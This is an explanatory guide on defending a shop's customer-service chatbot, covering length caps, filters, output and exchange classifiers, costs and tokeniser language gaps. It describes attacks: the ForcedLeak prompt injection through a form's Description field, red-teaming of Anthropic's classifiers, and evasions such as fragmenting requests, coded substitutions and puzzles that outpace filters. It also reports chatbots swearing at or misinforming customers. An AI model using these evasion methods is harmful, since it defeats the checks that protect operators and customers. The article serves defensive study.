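Noma first checked whether the assistant would answer general questions unrelated to Salesforce data, and it did. The student with the history essays relies on the same openness. Noma then compared the fields in the form and found the Description field "ideal" for the attack, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. The field accepted 42,000 characters, according to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*.

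A cap of 5,000 characters, or even 1,000, wouldn't have stopped the text that Noma used, although a cap seems sensible when few people need 42,000 characters to explain why they are interested in a product. Willison's *ForcedLeak* reproduces the text, which is only about 400 characters long, less than 1% of the space available.

The extra space could still have helped an attacker who wanted to hide the instructions in a long, believable enquiry. A much lower limit, perhaps 200 characters, would have blocked the text Noma used, but might not have blocked a shorter version. The case is therefore only weak evidence for caps on form fields.

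The assistant could send data out because Salesforce's list of trusted web addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired. Salesforce has since fixed the flaw and now enforces a list of permitted addresses, according to Security Affairs.

The lamp shop should set a separate limit for every source its assistant reads, including reviews, emails and forms. It should also limit how much text the server retrieves at once, because a customer's 20-word message might cause the server to add 20 long reviews to the context. Kim and colleagues found that even innocent text could weaken a model's safety training when there was enough of it. Their prompts also contained a malicious instruction, which the shop's system prompt would not, so the risk from long but honest documents is probably smaller. That risk is still a reason to retrieve three relevant reviews rather than all of them.

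### What theory says about filtering prompts

Length is a poor guide to danger, so an operator might rely on a filter that judges what a message means. Theory suggests that no such filter can work for every possible model.

Anil and colleagues cite an earlier result by Wolf and colleagues (2023), which assumes that a language model uses its context as evidence to update its predictions by the rules of probability. Under that assumption, some sufficiently long prompt will produce any given behaviour the model is capable of. This gives caps some theoretical support, because it suggests that more text gives an attacker more influence. But the result doesn't show where to set the cap, and a short prompt may also work.

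Ball and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that language models can exist for which no efficient filter can reliably tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. The argument depends on the filter having less computing power than the assistant, and operators normally want filters that are faster and cheaper to run. An attacker can then hide a request inside a puzzle that the assistant has time to solve but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the message from a harmless one.

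The proof assumes that no method can solve certain cryptographic puzzles quickly. Cryptographers widely accept assumptions of this kind, but nobody has proved them.

Although the theorem rules out a guarantee, a filter may still be useful to the lamp shop. The theorem shows that such models can exist, but the shop's model may not be one of them, and its customers may not send cryptographic puzzles. The argument is also weaker if the filter is as powerful as the assistant, as in the arrangement that Fraunhofer IIS describes. And a filter that an expert could defeat with a puzzle may still recognise a blunt instruction like the one used to take over the Twitter bot.

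## How well output classifiers work, and what they miss

No filter on incoming messages is guaranteed to work, so a lot depends on the check on the reply. Some of the most detailed tests of such checks come from Anthropic, whose Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop people from using Claude to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025). Anthropic has since replaced it with versions that build on its design.

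### Training a classifier from written rules

The *constitution* is a list of rules in plain English about what the assistant may and may not discuss. The one for chemical weapons forbids helping someone to obtain or purify restricted chemicals, but allows explanations of school chemistry and household products. The researchers turn these rules into a classifier in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions about each topic in the constitution, then writes harmful and harmless replies to them.
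2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and rewords the examples and adds known jailbreak techniques, so that the same content appears in many forms.
4. The researchers add ordinary harmless conversations and train two classifiers on the result.

The input classifier reads the user's message and also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier reads only the reply. Like HaloGuard 2.0, it produces an estimate at every token, but it estimates the probability that the whole reply will be harmful. The server stops the reply if any estimate passes a threshold.

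Lower estimates afterwards would make no difference, so if p_t is the estimate at token t, what matters in use is the highest estimate so far:

M_t = max(p_1, …, p_t)

Training on M_t from the start can be unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token. Sharma and colleagues therefore begin with p_t and switch gradually, using

(1 − ω)·p_t + ω·M_t

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training.

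Every token in a harmful training reply carries the label "harmful", even the tokens in harmless opening sentences. HaloGuard 2.0's developers avoided this by marking where the harm begins.

Adding examples based on the rules about permitted content improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40%, apparently because the examples showed the boundary between permitted and prohibited content. An operator who writes a policy for a classifier should therefore list both what the assistant may say and what it may not.

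### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic first tested a prototype by *red-teaming*, asking people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and gave them ten questions about weapons. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that would get detailed answers to nearly all the questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each report and paid $95,000 in total.

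The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Even across several reports, no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six questions.

The test was demanding because participants knew how the system worked and were told which answers had counted. Those who submitted the most successful reports mostly exploited the automated grading. Some reworded a question until it sounded innocent, and others got very long answers that were likely to mention something on the grader's list.

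But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The result shows that determined attackers can fail against a very strict classifier, but it is little evidence of how they would fare against one that customers would tolerate.

### A version that people could use

Sharma and colleagues then trained new classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. They added more rules about harmless content, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model to reduce the cost. Of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks, 86% worked on the model when it had only safety training, and fewer than 5% worked when the new classifiers protected it.

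The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations. They added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The conversations used for that estimate averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so the percentage could be quite different for a shop's much shorter chats.

The two systems' results can't be combined, because people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype but not its successor, and only the successor had a tolerable refusal rate. The automatic attacks included methods absent from the classifiers' training, but they couldn't adapt to the system as a person would.

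### What each layer contributed

Sharma and colleagues also took a random sample of the red-teaming prompts and tested how many succeeded as they added each layer of protection.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The 14% here is much lower than the 86% in the automatic test because the prompts were different. Many participants had softened their questions to get past the classifiers, so even an unprotected model often gave an answer that wasn't harmful enough to count. The automatic test left out prompts that failed against an unprotected model.

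In this comparison, the input classifier seems to account for most of the drop in successful attacks. However, whichever classifier runs first is credited with attacks that both would have caught. The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the remaining successful attacks, but this doesn't show how well it would work alone.

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report that the output classifier did better on jailbreaks with unfamiliar disguises than on familiar ones, the opposite of what one would expect. They suggest two reasons. The new disguises changed the user's message, which the output classifier never reads, so the replies may still have been familiar. The disguises also tended to make the model write worse replies, which looked more suspicious. Both reasons support checking the reply, because an attacker can reword a request without changing the answer nearly as much.

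### Replies that make sense only with the request

An attacker can also disguise the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses found in further testing of the original design.

An attacker can scatter a request in fragments through a long, harmless text. The input classifier may not detect the request, but the model can put it back together. An attacker can also get the model to replace dangerous words with innocent ones. A classifier that checks only the reply might then be unable to tell that "food flavouring" stands for a chemical.

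Disguises like these make the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests attackers could find others that lower accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier. It checks the user's message, then the reply in batches as the model writes it, using the conversation as context. This lets it connect a coded word with the request that defined it. If it misses a request scattered through the user's message, it may still detect it when the model starts to reassemble it in the reply.

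The designs were compared on serious failures, meaning attacks that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate.

Two failures are too few for much confidence in that figure. If the new design had been no better than the old one, the testers would have found about four failures in 226,000 attempts on average, and two or fewer by luck about one time in five. Some other evidence also suggests that the new design is better. Four of the attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

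The exchange classifier also used a larger model than the older output classifier, which made it about 50% more expensive. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model rather than the added context. The case for context is still strong, because a classifier can't decode a reply if the key is in a message it isn't given.

### Making the check cheaper

The next version used a *cascade*, in which a classifier that takes little compute checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a better one. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because it doesn't block anything itself. It passed on about 100 of every 1,000 exchanges.

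The cascade used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, partly because its second stage used a newer and more efficient model. Red-teamers found five serious failures in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as before. People who adapt their attacks to a particular published filter usually get past it eventually. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did so here, with substantial effort and automated tools.

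Although the first classifier was only about a third of the size of the second, it accounted for about 77% of the cascade's cost because it had to read everything. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a *linear probe*. As a language model writes each token, it produces large sets of internal numbers called *activations*. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

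p = σ(w·a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability. The model has already calculated the activations to write its reply, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma models, a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

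The training method also deals with replies that begin harmlessly. During training, the probe's score at each token is the average of the total w·a + b over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't cause a false alarm. A score above zero means that harm is more likely than not. The weight of a token's error in training then depends on its score z_t:

weight of token t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

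Suppose three tokens in a harmful reply score −3, −2 and 3. Their weights are about 0.2%, 0.7% and 99.1%. The probe therefore incurs almost no penalty for treating the first two as harmless, even though the whole reply is labelled "harmful". In a harmless reply, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the token the probe most confidently mistakes for harmful, the mistake that would cut off a customer's answer.

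The final system runs the probe on every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a separate classifier. For those, it combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either score alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Red-teamers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts, after an estimated 1,736 hours of work.

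| System | Cost of checking, compared with the older design | Serious failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most impressive result. The final system's lower failure rate, in the last row, is based on a single failure, so the system may be no more robust than the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the year before, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of requests. The exchange classifier and the cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system.

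An operator who rents a model can't copy this arrangement, because the AI company doesn't normally share the activations. The lamp shop could still build a cascade, for example by using ordinary code to find replies that mention money and running a classifier only on those.

### From weapons to a returns policy

All these results concern information about weapons, and they don't show how well a classifier would enforce a shop's returns policy. An attack counted only if it produced detailed answers to at least six questions, since someone building a weapon needs a long series of correct instructions. The system may therefore have let through more harmful replies than the rate of five per million suggests. That threshold is too high for the lamp shop, which can lose money from one sentence.

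The false-positive rates may not carry over either. Few Claude users ask about anything close to chemical weapons, so most of the 5,000 conversations were easy to classify. The 2025 classifiers did worse on subjects closer to chemical weapons. They blocked an extra 3.4% of users' chemistry conversations, and they wrongly flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

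Many customers write to shops about refunds, so a check on refund promises would constantly have to judge borderline replies. For example, "You can return it within 30 days" states the policy correctly, but dropping the last three words makes it wrong. The chemistry results are probably a better guide to how such a check would perform than the 0.38 points.

The two tasks also need different knowledge. Fixed rules can describe a recipe for a chemical weapon because it is dangerous whoever asks for it, but whether the shop owes someone a refund depends on what they bought and when. Two public cases and an invented one show how much the knowledge needed can vary.

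### DPD's swearing chatbot

In January 2024, the delivery company DPD switched off the AI part of its customer-service chat after it swore at a customer, according to the BBC's *DPD error caused chatbot to swear at customer*. The customer seems to have asked the chatbot to swear, since it offered to be helpful "even if it means swearing" in the reply quoted by Fortune (2024).

An output check with a list of swear words would have caught this. Such a check needs to know almost nothing about the business.

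The same list would have missed much of the rest of the conversation. The chatbot also called DPD the "worst delivery firm in the world" and described it as slow and unreliable, according to HCAMag's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*. None of that contains a swear word. A topic check might have caught the chatbot's haiku about its own uselessness, but probably not its comments about DPD's service, because a delivery company's assistant is supposed to talk about deliveries.

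To catch the criticism of DPD, a classifier would need a policy against insulting the company. The policy would have to name DPD and specify what the assistant may still admit. "I'm sorry, our driver delivered your parcel to the wrong house" is critical of DPD, but a customer whose parcel is missing needs to hear it.

Word lists can also block innocent text. Virgin Money apologised after its chatbot told off a customer for using the word "virgin" (Hogg, 2025, *Virgin Money chatbot tells off customer who typed word ‘virgin’*). The chatbot was reacting to the customer's message, but an output filter with the same rule could block any reply that named the bank.

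### An independent test of simple filters

In *SoK*, a survey and test of attacks and defences, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how large the drawbacks of simple filters can be. They used 100 harmful requests, 20 ways of disguising them and 11 models. If a reply contained a phrase from a list, their output filter replaced it with a refusal. Their input filter removed words such as "bomb" and "kill" from the request and also looked for signs of a refusal.

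The table gives results for five models that anyone can download. It includes PrimeGuard, a defence that assesses the risk of a request and decides how to handle it. The last column shows the loss of accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions. The unprotected models answered 73.8% of these correctly.

| Defence | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
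|---|---|---|---|
| Output word filter | 37.9% | 2.5% | 34.0 |
| Input word filter | 37.9% | 7.4% | 55.2 |
| PrimeGuard | 37.9% | 6.9% | 4.0 |

The output filter stopped more attacks than the input filter and reduced accuracy less, but the models still lost almost half of their correct answers with it. On six commercial models, the output filter cut attack success from 26.5% to 2.7%, and the input filter cut it from 26.6% to 9.9%. Accuracy on those six models fell from 89.2% by 60.6 points with the output filter and by 69.0 points with the input filter.

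Hong and colleagues built these filters as crude baselines, so a good commercial product should reduce performance far less. The results mainly show why an operator should never accept a figure for blocked attacks without one for the effect on harmless requests, since a filter that blocked every reply would stop every attack. PrimeGuard's much smaller loss suggests that judging a request's risk works better than matching words, although PrimeGuard reduced performance more on open-ended tasks than on multiple-choice questions.

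Hong and colleagues also found that changing the prompt shown with a reply can change whether a classifier marks the reply as harmful, which is a problem for exchange classifiers. They gave a classifier from HarmBench saved replies to one kind of attack. When the classifier also received the attacker's full message, it marked 83% to 94% of the replies as harmful. When it received the plain question behind the attack instead, it marked only 3% to 18% of the same replies.

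This classifier decides whether a reply matches a description of forbidden behaviour, and the attacker's message was a poor description. Anthropic trained its exchange classifiers for a different task, so they may not have the same fault. But the result shows that including the request can mislead a classifier as well as help it. An operator who switches from an output classifier to an exchange classifier should test again on real conversations.

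### Air Canada's advice on refunds

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. It also linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

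A harm classifier would have passed this reply, but a factual-support check could have caught it. The check would have needed the current bereavement policy, but no information about Moffatt, and it would have had to detect that the reply contradicted the policy on people who had already travelled.

A weaker check that tested only whether the reply cited a relevant page would have passed it. The link didn't help Air Canada at the tribunal, where Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

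Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so the mistake may not have come from a language model. If staff had written the reply in advance, they could have checked it against the policy once, before any customer saw it. A language model can word its answer differently each time, so the airline would have had to check every reply.

### A deal that the reply doesn't describe

In a harder case for the lamp shop, a customer might write, "I'll give you $1 for the $80 brass lamp. Do we have a deal?" and the assistant might answer, "Yes, that's a deal!"

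The reply doesn't contain a price, a product or a forbidden word. A check that compared prices in the reply with the catalogue would find nothing to compare, and a factual-support check would find no claim about the returns policy. The promise appears only when the two messages are read together. Anthropic's researchers found the same problem with coded replies, although this customer didn't need a code.

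An exchange classifier could catch an assistant agreeing to sell a customer a lamp for $1 if it had a rule that the assistant may not negotiate. The classifier might not need to know the lamp's price, since agreeing to any offer from a customer would break the rule. If the server set the price at checkout, the customer wouldn't get the lamp for $1, but would still have the message agreeing to that price.

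### When the classifier is right and the reply still gets through

During red-teaming of Anthropic's prototype, a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a reply. As a result, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, although the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful replies.

That is roughly 100 words of English. "We will refund you in full" is only six, so a fault like this could make the classifier useless against false promises in a shop's chat. Cunningham and colleagues found other software faults that worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

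A streaming classifier can also correctly stop a harmful reply too late, even when the software works properly. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, but in 117 cases (1.17%) the text before the stop was already harmful. That rate is low for weapons instructions, which take many sentences to explain, and would probably be higher for promises and insults, which can take only a few words.

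Changes to the assistant can cause failures too. DPD, which had used AI in its chat for several years, blamed the swearing on an error after a system update the day before. The chat's earlier record did not predict how the updated version would behave.

The lamp shop can test for faults like these without a red team. The owner could keep a short list of replies that the classifier must always block, such as a full refund on a two-year-old lamp, and have a test version of the assistant send them through the real checks to a real phone. The owner should check which messages appear on the phone, because a log might record a block even though the customer received the message. The owner should repeat the test after every update, and should also run it once with the classifier switched off to see whether the server holds replies back or sends them unchecked.

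## What each defence costs operators and customers

Repeating those tests after every update takes up the owner's time, which is one of the costs of running an output classifier. Caps and restrictions have costs too. Here is a rough comparison for the lamp shop:

| | Length and turn caps | Output classifier | Restricted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per conversation | None, and they lower the model bill | Up to about a cent | Almost none |
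| Delay | Too short to notice | Very short on WhatsApp, but many seconds in web chat if the server holds back whole replies | Too short to notice, apart from logging in |
| Engineering and upkeep | A few lines of code, and a review when the shop changes model | A policy, a threshold and regular tests | Most of the work at the start, then updates when the shop's rules change |
| Customers wrongly blocked | People with long complaints or pasted text, and speakers of some languages | People whose harmless replies resemble harmful ones | People whose problem the rules didn't anticipate |
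| Harm let through | Anything that fits within the cap | Some of the harm it looks for, and most other kinds | Anything the assistant only says |

### Money per conversation

Under the lamp shop's limits, the model reads up to 37,250 tokens in a ten-turn conversation and writes up to 3,000. AWS's price list, *Amazon Bedrock*, shows that GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced OpenAI model, costs $2.20 per million tokens read and $13.20 per million written in the eastern United States. Ignoring any discount for caching, the ten-turn conversation would cost at most about 12 cents, and a forty-turn one up to $1.21.

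A cap costs nothing per message and prevents some of this spending. Without one, a single 100,000-character message would add about 5.5 cents to the bill at that turn and at every later one. The shop could ignore one such message, but not an automated stream of them.

A classifier adds to the bill. AWS charges $0.15 per 1,000 *text units* for its content filter, which detects harmful text. A text unit is up to 1,000 characters, and AWS rounds up, so a reply at the shop's 300-token limit, about 1,200 characters, counts as two. Lowering the limit to 250 tokens, or about 1,000 characters, would roughly halve the cost of filtering the longest replies.

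AWS's factual-support check costs less per unit, at $0.10 per 1,000 units, but AWS also charges for the customer's question and the documents used to check the reply. If the returns policy and order record came to 4,000 characters, a check could use seven units and cost more than twice as much as the content filter.

AWS also offers GPT OSS Safeguard, the OpenAI model that applies a policy the operator writes. Its smaller version costs $0.07 per million tokens read and $0.20 per million written. Google's screening service is free for the first 2 million tokens a month and then costs $0.10 per million, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor*.

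The table shows the cost of checking ten full-length replies, assuming that GPT OSS Safeguard processes a 1,500-token policy with each reply and generates 200 tokens to reach a verdict.

| Check | Cost for ten replies |
|---|---|
| AWS content filter | 0.30 cents |
| AWS factual-support check | 0.70 cents |
| GPT OSS Safeguard, smaller version | 0.17 cents |
| Google Model Armor, after the free allowance | 0.03 cents |

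Using both AWS checks would add about 8% to the cost of the 12-cent conversation. With GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs a tenth as much as Terra, the same checks would add more than 80%. The 23.7% that Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added to its own running costs is therefore a poor guide to what a shop would pay.

Small shops may pay nothing. Google's free allowance covers about 660 of these conversations a month if the shop checks only the replies. Microsoft also bills in units of up to 1,000 characters, and its 5,000 free units a month cover 250 conversations. AWS doesn't charge for word lists or fixed-pattern checks, so a swear-word filter would be free.

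Prices also change quickly. AWS cut the price of its content filter by 80% in December 2024, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), and now charges $0.07 instead of $0.15 through a newer interface. Prices vary by location too. *Amazon Bedrock pricing*, on AWS's European site, lists the filter at about €0.26.

### How long the customer waits

Unlike a length check, a classifier has to run a model, and in a streamed chat it has to keep up with the assistant.

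Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, timed StreamGuard, a family of classifiers from the company SB Intuitions. StreamGuard predicts from a partial reply how harmful the finished reply is likely to be, whereas many streaming classifiers look for the point at which a reply becomes harmful.

To train StreamGuard, the researchers had four models write four continuations each for every unfinished reply. Another classifier scored the results from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), and StreamGuard learned to predict the average. Suppose a reply begins "A 100-watt bulb will fit". If 12 of the 16 continuations warn about fire and score 0, and four tell the customer to go ahead and score 1, the target is 0.25, so StreamGuard learns that this opening is usually harmless.

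StreamGuard took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision, depending on its size. The two assistants in the test took 9.8 and 99.2 milliseconds to write each token. Kavumba and colleagues divide the classifier's time per decision, r, by the assistant's time per token, g:

ρ = r/g

If ρ is below 1, the decision normally arrives before the next token does. Otherwise, roughly ρ, rounded up, minus 1 extra tokens reach the customer. With the faster assistant, a classifier that took 25 milliseconds would have a ρ of about 2.6 and let two more tokens through. The highest ρ in the test was 0.97, for the largest version of StreamGuard with the faster assistant.

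That leaves almost no margin, and because these times are averages, some decisions would arrive late. The researchers also ran the models on powerful NVIDIA H100 chips. A shop that uses another company's classifier has to send the text over the internet, which could easily take longer than the decision.

The fastest version was also the least accurate on harmless replies. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the learned values that determine its behaviour.

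| Version of StreamGuard | Time per decision | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 0.3B | 2.4 ms | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| Llama 1B | 3.2 ms | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 1B | 3.7 ms | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3B | 6.0 ms | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 8B | 9.5 ms | 4.5% | 4.9% |

The false-alarm rates come from a stress test of harmless replies that share many words with dangerous requests, so they should be much lower for ordinary shop conversations. In its strict setting, the largest version of the rival classifier Qwen3Guard-Stream wrongly flagged 4.6% of the harmless replies and missed 7.9% of the harmful ones.

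The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of the harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, though a customer could still have read most of that sentence. When trained on the worst continuation instead of the average, the classifier reacted sooner and flagged 95.1% by the same point, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

All the harmful replies in StreamGuard's training data answered harmful prompts. Its results therefore provide little evidence of how well it would catch an assistant's mistakes with honest customers. The same is true of the classifier that Li and colleagues trained.

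### Holding back a reply on WhatsApp and in web chat

The faster assistant in StreamGuard's test would take about three seconds to write a 300-token reply, and the slower one about 30. On WhatsApp, the customer has to wait for the whole reply even without a classifier. If the classifier checks the reply as the assistant writes it, only the last decision remains when the reply is complete, so checking adds less than a hundredth of a second. Even a hosted classifier that took half a second would add little to the customer's wait.

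In a streamed web chat with the slower assistant, the customer would normally see the first word almost as soon as the assistant wrote it and could read while the rest arrived. If the server held the reply until it was complete, the customer would look at an empty box for 30 seconds, though the full reply would arrive at about the same time as with streaming. If the server instead checked and released the reply 20 tokens at a time, the initial wait would fall to about two seconds, but the classifier would have to judge unfinished text.

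The slower assistant would also take longer to reply than the 25 seconds WhatsApp's typing indicator lasts. Removing the classifier wouldn't help, because the delay would come from the assistant itself. Kavumba and colleagues used basic software and expect both assistants and classifiers to run faster in commercial services.

### Keeping the checks working

A length cap needs little maintenance, but a classifier has its own limits, which the shop's programmer has to handle. One version of Google Cloud's documentation gives a limit of 10,000 tokens for Model Armor's harmful-content filter, while another gives 65,536 for the service. Either is enough for a single reply, but a forty-turn conversation at the lamp shop's limits holds 22,000 tokens of messages and replies. An operator who wants to check the whole conversation should test Model Armor's limit first.

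The server also has to handle skipped checks correctly. If a text is too long and the filter finds nothing, Google's service returns "EXECUTION_SKIPPED", not "NO_MATCH_FOUND". A server that blocks only on a match would treat the skipped check as a pass.

Microsoft's text check accepts up to 10,000 characters per request, according to Defra, the UK government's environment department. That is about 2,500 tokens of English, less than half of a ten-turn conversation.

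Google also limits requests to 1,200 a minute by default. A lamp shop would rarely need that many, but any outside service can refuse a request or go offline. The owner has to decide in advance whether the server should send replies unchecked or hold them back when that happens. Holding them back makes sense for replies about refunds. For questions about opening hours, the server could send an answer that staff have already approved.

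Classifiers can change without the operator doing anything. AWS, for example, applies updates automatically, so a classifier that a shop tested in March may behave differently in June. AWS recommends that operators keep testing their settings.

Restrictions on the assistant's actions take more programming at the start. The lamp shop needs a login, a way to find a customer's own orders and code that applies the refund rules. After that, most of the work comes from changes to the business. If the owner extends the returns period from 30 days to 60, someone has to change one number in the refund code and update the policy that the assistant reads.

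### Who runs into a length cap

A cap of 1,000 characters allows about 170 words of English. That is plenty for a question about delivery but may be too little for a customer who has already contacted the shop twice and wants to explain everything that went wrong.

A cap that blocks less than 1% of messages may still block many of the most important ones. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 messages, of which 500 are complaints. If the cap blocks 10% of the complaints and 0.2% of the rest, it blocks 50 complaints and 19 other messages. That is only about 0.7% of all messages, but nearly three-quarters of the blocked ones are complaints. These numbers are invented, but the owner could do the same calculation with the shop's old emails, counting complaints separately.

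Customers also paste text they didn't write. Someone might copy a whole order confirmation because they don't know which number the shop needs, or send an error log from the app that controls a smart lamp. Logs are especially likely to exceed a token cap because they contain long strings of letters and numbers. The shop could reduce this problem by providing a separate field for the order number and letting customers attach logs that go to staff rather than to the assistant.

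### The same cap in different languages

A token cap also lets customers write less in some languages than in others. Developers build the vocabulary of a *tokeniser*, the software that divides text into tokens, from pieces of text that occur often in a large collection. A common English word is usually a single token, but a word in a language that rarely appears in the collection may be split into many.

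In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) compared tokenisers on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The second column shows how many tokens an OpenAI tokeniser released in 2024 needed for each language, relative to English. The third shows what this means for the lamp shop's 250-token cap.

| Language | Tokens for the same text (English = 1) | What fits in 250 tokens, as a length in English |
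|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1,000 characters |
| Spanish | 1.23 | 810 characters |
| Hindi | 1.53 | 650 characters |
| Bengali | 1.69 | 590 characters |
| Tamil | 2.31 | 430 characters |
| Yoruba | 3.14 | 320 characters |
| Amharic | 6.76 | 150 characters |

The original message about the cracked lampshade was 75 characters long. A customer could say about twice that much in Amharic before reaching the cap, or 13 times that much in English.

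Câmara founded a company that develops language models and has an interest in showing that existing tokenisers serve some languages badly. But Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found the same general pattern with this tokeniser. They translated 120 pieces of beginner programming help, which are probably closer to customer support than a legal declaration is. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.09 times and Yoruba 2.37 times. Speakers of the language checked only the Bengali and Hindi translations.

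The texts kept programming terms in English, which lowered the Bengali figure. The figure rose to 1.79 in short explanations written mostly in Bengali script. A customer who mixes English product names into a message may therefore fit slightly more text under the length cap.

Token counts also vary among European languages. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, found an average of 1.23 tokens per word in English and about 3.1 in Greek and Maltese. The choice of model also matters, since Greek needed 2.29 tokens per word with one tokeniser and 5.73 with another. These figures don't show exactly how much less a customer can say, because languages need different numbers of words for the same message.

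More balanced training data would help but probably wouldn't remove the differences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports large gaps even between single-language tokenisers with the same amount of training data and the same vocabulary size. The gaps shrank substantially when tokens could extend across the spaces between words.

### Changing the model can change the cap

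*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) measured seven tokenisers in current use. Six needed about 52,000 to 54,000 tokens for the same collection of English news, while the tokeniser for Anthropic's latest Claude models needed about 84,000. If the lamp shop switched to Claude and kept its cap at 250 tokens, its English-speaking customers would lose more than a third of the space for each message.

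French needed between 31% and 58% more tokens than English, depending on the tokeniser. Serval reports that the French translations had 1.18 times as many characters as the English originals, and that OpenAI's tokeniser used 1.15 times as many tokens per character. French therefore needed 36% more tokens with that tokeniser (1.18 × 1.15 ≈ 1.36).

A character cap removes the differences in how many tokens languages use per character, but not the differences in how many characters they need to express the same meaning. French customers would still have less room than English ones, while Chinese customers would have more, because written Chinese packs more meaning into each character. For most languages, a character cap is still much fairer than a token cap.

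Serval has developed a tokeniser for French, so he isn't neutral either. His figures for Claude also come from a counting service whose results Anthropic describes as estimates. The shop can easily check the effect itself by running the same few messages, translated into its customers' languages, through any model it considers. If it keeps a token cap behind the character cap, it should set the token cap for the language that needs the most tokens. Amharic speakers would need a cap of about 1,700 tokens to get the room that English speakers get from 250.

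### Rejecting, shortening or splitting a long message

Suppose a customer has written a 2,000-character complaint and the limit is 1,000. In web chat, the customer needs a minute or two to deal with a rejection, provided the page keeps the text in the box. On WhatsApp, the customer only learns about the limit after sending the message and has to copy it back to edit it. An annoyed customer may give up, so the rejection should offer a way to reach a person.

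If the server silently cuts the message to 1,000 characters, the customer doesn't have to edit it, but an answer that ignores half the complaint would probably annoy them more than a rejection. If the server does shorten a message, it should at least show the customer where it cut the text.

Customers can still say everything by splitting a message that exceeds the length cap in two, and many will do this without being told to. However, the assistant may answer the first half before the second arrives. For example, it might apologise for a cracked lampshade and offer a replacement, then learn that the customer has already had two replacements and wants a refund.

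Splitting a message also costs the shop more. The model would process 1,500 tokens, including the system prompt, to answer one 500-token message. If the customer sent two 250-token messages instead, the model would process up to 3,050 tokens and write two replies. A cap meant to reduce the shop's bill can therefore raise it if honest customers have to split their messages.

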